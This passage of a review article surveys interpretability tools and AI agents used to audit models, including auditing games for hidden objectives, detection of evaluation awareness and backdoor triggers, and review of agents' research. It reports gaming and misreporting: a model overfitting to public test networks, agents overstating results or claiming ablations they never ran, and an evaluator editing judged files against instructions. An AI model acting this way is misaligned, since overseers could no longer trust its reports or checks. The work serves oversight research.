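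In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so this is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

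### Does specialisation pay?

Training clearly helps a model read activations. On the facts that Li and colleagues tested, the Llama reader averaged 0.64, while the untrained Patchscopes method averaged 0.38. All the trained oracles also beat Patchscopes on the invented biographies.

The advantage is much smaller when the general model can read the text instead. It disappears on the facts Li and colleagues used, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their standard tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that just prompting a model worked well for detecting its false statements.

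Reading activations helped in at least one case. Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness when given activations from the last 50 tokens, beating an ordinary copy of Qwen that had the full text. It scored 1.26 when given only the last token's activation.

Giving readers extra training on particular tasks has not helped so far. Bauer and colleagues tried this with their oracles, which consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Broader training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, and the set that included context prediction as well as questions and classifications gave better results on most tests than the set without it. Like SAEs, readers are therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for than for answering a fixed question.

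### Is a narrow reader safer to trust?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for using a verbaliser, which describes a single activation, when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested. If the auditor instead showed the model the finished transcript and asked, the model might notice clues it had missed at the time. The researchers speculate that the verbaliser is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. They also point out that the model might lie, while training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation as fully as possible.

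They compare this approach with questioning the target, but the first reason also applies to a general agent that reads the whole transcript. The second also applies if that agent might have its own reasons to mislead the auditor.

The method gave plausible results. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said so. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions that were both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate.

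Critics object that a reader made from a large language model is used for a narrow task but has broad abilities. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, points out that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own abilities as a capable model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to a statement, and the verbaliser might infer things the activation does not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to invent an answer.

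The incentive to be complete is also weaker than it sounds. With an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, the reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations, so a verbaliser could leave out something important without making reconstruction much worse. It could also hide information in its choice of words. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a hidden code, but they expect that much longer training could eventually produce one.

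A model trained to read other models may be unable to put some dangerous information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't state its own trigger, though mechanistic methods can detect it. An organiser could test this by giving a verbaliser and a weight-comparison method the same backdoored models and scoring both on whether they recover the trigger.

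## General AI agents as solvers, and how their work is checked

A verbaliser describes one activation at a time, so someone still has to choose the activation, interpret the description and test that interpretation. A general AI agent can do this work. It is a language model that can run code or call other tools, read the results and choose its next step.

### Hypothesis, experiment, revision

MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an early "automated interpretability agent" that plans and runs tests on another system, then explains that system's behaviour. In a related benchmark, FIND (2023), the solver must describe in words a function that it can query but not look inside.

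The laboratory's next agent, MAIA (2024), studied networks that process images. *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses MAIA, prints the agent's instructions and shows that it can look at the real images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response to each. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on beaches, for example, MAIA could generate images of a dog indoors and an empty beach to find out which matters. It runs a few small experiments, revises its hypothesis and repeats. After 25 rounds, the researchers ask it for a conclusion.

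MAIA originally ran on a version of GPT-4 and had to put all its code inside one fixed function. Its successor, SAIA, runs on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later code, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025).

The MAIA tools listed in *AnyBottle* change only the network's input. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that also changes activations. The agent, HyVE, receives a circuit that somebody has already located and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It explains one part of the circuit at a time:

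1. It writes code to record the part's activations or attention patterns, and summarises what it sees.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It plans an intervention, states which result would refute the hypothesis, and writes code to run the test.
4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another one, up to a limit of three.

One of the test models computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, as in the Tracr example, so for c x a it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE found that the first block of neurons behaved differently on x than on other letters, and hypothesized that the block detects x. To test this, it swapped the block's activations between x and the other letters. If the hypothesis is right, giving the final a the activations of an x should change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3. The outputs did shift as if the letters had changed.

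Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 of the small InterpBench transformers. They already knew the role of each of the 163 parts from the programs behind the models. HyVE had to assign every part one of five labels and describe the model's overall task:

| Language model running HyVE | Correct labels (%) | Correct task descriptions (%) | Code that ran without error (%) | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
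|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 63 | 52 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 75 | 93 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 83 | 80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 62 | 0.71 |

A solver that always chose the most common label would be right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because it mixed up array dimensions or misused a software library. Skipping the tests lowered Gemini's score for task descriptions by 14 percentage points and Claude's by 10, but GPT-5.4's by only 3.

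The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it changed the activations of the model under study in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed that model, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A contest that scored only the task description would have ranked the two agents equally.

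Results on the small models also did not predict results on a real one. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained 8 of its 10 parts correctly and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini, which had been the best at describing tasks on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its benchmark score alone.

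### Published circuits and what agents remember

Khan and colleagues left indirect object identification out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the published circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that this can happen. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. When they asked Claude directly about the indirect object identification circuit, it listed the attention heads by number and gave the published role of each.

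An organiser could easily have missed this, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the circuit, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still got some of the roles wrong.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

If a head gives a name 0.9 of its attention and the shuffled value is 0.1, the agent sees 0.5 when α is 0.5. The score fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent was not answering from memory alone. Below that level, the noise made little difference. The agent may still have seen the pattern or filled in the rest from memory.

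The agent averaged 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit, but it did no better overall than the same language model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step. This comparison covers only the final explanations, not the agent's ability to test its ideas on new prompts.

The human explanations used as the answer key were also imperfect. According to one published analysis, a certain attention head attends to the previous token. But when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

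They therefore propose a check that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between heads. An agent that sorts heads into groups by function should put heads a short distance apart in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

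s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6, and swapping the two values gives −0.6. On the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, the human grouping averaged 0.21, the agent's groupings 0.03 and random ones −0.28. An organiser could compute this score automatically for any model with accessible weights. But it tests only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

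### Agents as auditors

Auditing games avoid the problem of published answers if the organisers keep the planted behaviour secret. In 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the game that three of four human teams had won. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

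If attempts were independent and someone could always recognise a correct answer, four attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would be enough to reach about 43%. The system used many agents, which suggests they often made the same mistakes or the combining agent failed to recognise a correct answer.

Winning this game required interpretability tools and a search of the training data. In AuditBench, by contrast, black-box tools were the most useful. Sheshadri and colleagues also observed that agents often tried an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Anthropic's agent may do worse than 42% on other models, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used for the test.

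Anthropic built two more agents with narrower jobs. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

Agents can also investigate behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each prompt and have a language model pick out anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model kept making the same programming error, and the agent traced this to misleading parameter names. Anyone can check that explanation by renaming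 the parameters and seeing whether the error stops.

The measured outcome of each experiment gives the researchers a reliable answer key, though they do not treat the agents' explanations as correct. They used this key to test whether another agent could predict the outcomes. That agent did no better with activation readers or SAEs than with the transcript alone. A contest organiser could use the same procedure to produce thousands of questions about natural flaws, but would have to prevent entrants who could run the model from simply trying each change, for instance by tightly limiting computation.

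### Language models in ARC's contest

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge let entrants use agents freely but asked them to disclose how much of the code and text language models had written. Entrants also had to make clear in their write-ups when they had not validated a model's explanation of why a method worked.

In nearly every write-up from the last weeks of Phase 1, entrants disclose that agents ran most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant, whose report runs to 82 pages, never opened a code editor during the contest.

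Another entrant left almost all of the research to models, including the ideas. When the score suddenly improved, the entrant asked a second model to investigate, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. Later, Anthropic's Claude Fable began generating its own test networks. The entrant was unsure whether this was another attempt to game the score, and stopped the model from using them for evaluation.

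The models were good at trying many ideas and recording the failures. The same entrant published a list of 69 rejected approaches, each with the measurement that ruled it out. But some of the scripts behind these measurements contained a statistical error. They were supposed to separate a method's bias b, which stays the same in every run, from its random variance σ². For three runs, the average squared error of a single run is M₁ = b² + σ², and the squared error of the three runs' average is M₃ = b² + σ²/3. The scripts reported M₃ as the squared bias, when the correct value is

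b² = (3M₃ − M₁) / 2.

If a method has no bias and a variance of 3, then M₁ = 3 and M₃ = 1, so the scripts would report a squared bias of 1 instead of 0. This error caused at least one method to fail a test for bias even though its measured bias was consistent with zero.

Several people complained about the models' writing or illustrations. In *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, Bulzan describes asking GPT-5.6 to illustrate an idea and throwing away the whole first result. Bulzan got better pictures by working on one small element at a time, and found the models useful for spotting overlapping text. In the discussion that followed, an organiser said that language models had written most of the text in many reports, and thought a few more hours of human editing would have improved the majority. Another participant struggled to read reports of 20 to 50 pages and suggested a 10-page limit.

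About 20 of the 311 entrants published their findings, so these accounts are a selected sample. Entrants also had a reason to publish, since a write-up greatly improved their chances of winning the prize for algorithmic ideas. Nobody compared similar entrants with and without language models. The contest is therefore good evidence that people can hand most of the experimental work to agents, but weak evidence about how much the agents improved the results.

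### Could an agent solve the small puzzles?

Several solvers of Jane Street's puzzles had help from language models. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD*, for example, describes one solver's use of Claude Code with Opus 4.6. A person was involved each time, so these accounts can't show how far an agent would have got alone.

An organiser could test an agent by running it many times on the same puzzle, without web access or human help. The older puzzles are no longer suitable because their solutions are public and a newer model may have learned them in training. Bau Lab's monthly format could supply new puzzles, although somebody would still have to judge the explanations. The AlgZoo challenge needs no judge, and adding noise to the weights, as ARC suggests, would also stop an agent from relying on a remembered accuracy figure.

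### Checking an agent's research

Agents can produce interpretability research faster than people can check it. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago calls the field a "dream problem" for agents because they can run nearly all the experiments on a computer and test most claims by changing the model. But Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that reviewing and trusting the agents' work has become the bottleneck. His group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to do the reviewing. It applies three criteria:

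- **Coherence:** the work follows its plan, and the code and results support the claims.
- **Reproducibility:** the code runs, and an agent that has not seen the report can obtain the same results.
- **Generalisability:** the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research projects. Agents had carried out 20 of them, half as replications of published work and half as open-ended research. People had carried out the other 10. These are some of the problems in the agents' work, including one that Tan described in a talk:

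| Subject | What the agent claimed | What the code or results showed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | The evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one |
| A similar task | The circuit had passed validation | The code only checked whether the parts were on a list |
| Predicting acronyms | A correlation of 0.66 | The code used only the first 20 examples, and the full set gave 0.72 |
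| Unanswerable questions | The circuit was important | Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts |

Tan also found reports of ablations (experiments that switch off parts of a model) when the code contained none. A reviewer who read only the report could not have noticed this.

About 80% of the projects failed at least one check for coherence, and more than 90% failed at least one for reproducibility. These figures include the human projects and count any project that failed even one check, so they don't show that agents are worse researchers than people. One human project had no published code for two of its experiments, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

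Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It usually checked an agent's project in less than half an hour, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. When Bai and colleagues let MechEvalAgent read the code but not run it, or read only the report, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

Some of the 51 extra failures could be false alarms, because the researchers ran every evaluation three times and counted a failure if any run produced one. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, at least one of three runs would do so 14% of the time. The experts who rated the evaluator's judgements at more than 4.7 out of 5 were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each project.

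The evaluator also misbehaved in early tests, sometimes editing the files it was supposed to judge so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. Tan admitted that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. One option, borrowed from auditing games, would be to plant known errors in sound research projects and count how many the evaluator finds. Like planted behaviours in models, these errors might be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

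### Contests that agents can enter

Jane Street wrote that anyone who could solve its hand-built network had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. A correct answer stops being good evidence of a person's insight once an agent can find it quickly. The puzzle could still rank agents, and more fairly than it ranked people, because an organiser can give every agent the same tools and budget and repeat the test.

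The repetitions matter because agents' results vary so much between runs. An agent that succeeds 13% of the time would fail 16 attempts in a row about one time in nine. On a problem this hard, a contest that accepts one run per agent would therefore mostly measure luck.

Agents can also make many more submissions than people. Suppose a contest has 240 yes-or-no cases, about as many as the AIMO test. Random guessing gets 50% on average, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The best of 100 random entries would score about 58% on average, the same as the AIMO organisers' probe scored on their own sample. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will pick up such chance gains even if nobody intends to cheat. Organisers can limit submissions, as the AIMO contest does, but they also need a final test on cases that have never counted towards a visible score.

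Hidden test cases protect a contest that asks for predictions but not one that asks for an explanation, because an agent can correctly infer the task from a few examples and then make up the mechanism. Organisers could ask for the code and a complete record of the experiments, then rerun the experiments that support the main claims. They could also give the explanation to a new agent and test whether it predicts the model's behaviour in new situations better than an agent without the explanation. Tan's group uses a version of this test to judge generalisability. Comparing against an agent without the explanation is essential because a capable language model can often predict another model's behaviour from its transcripts alone.
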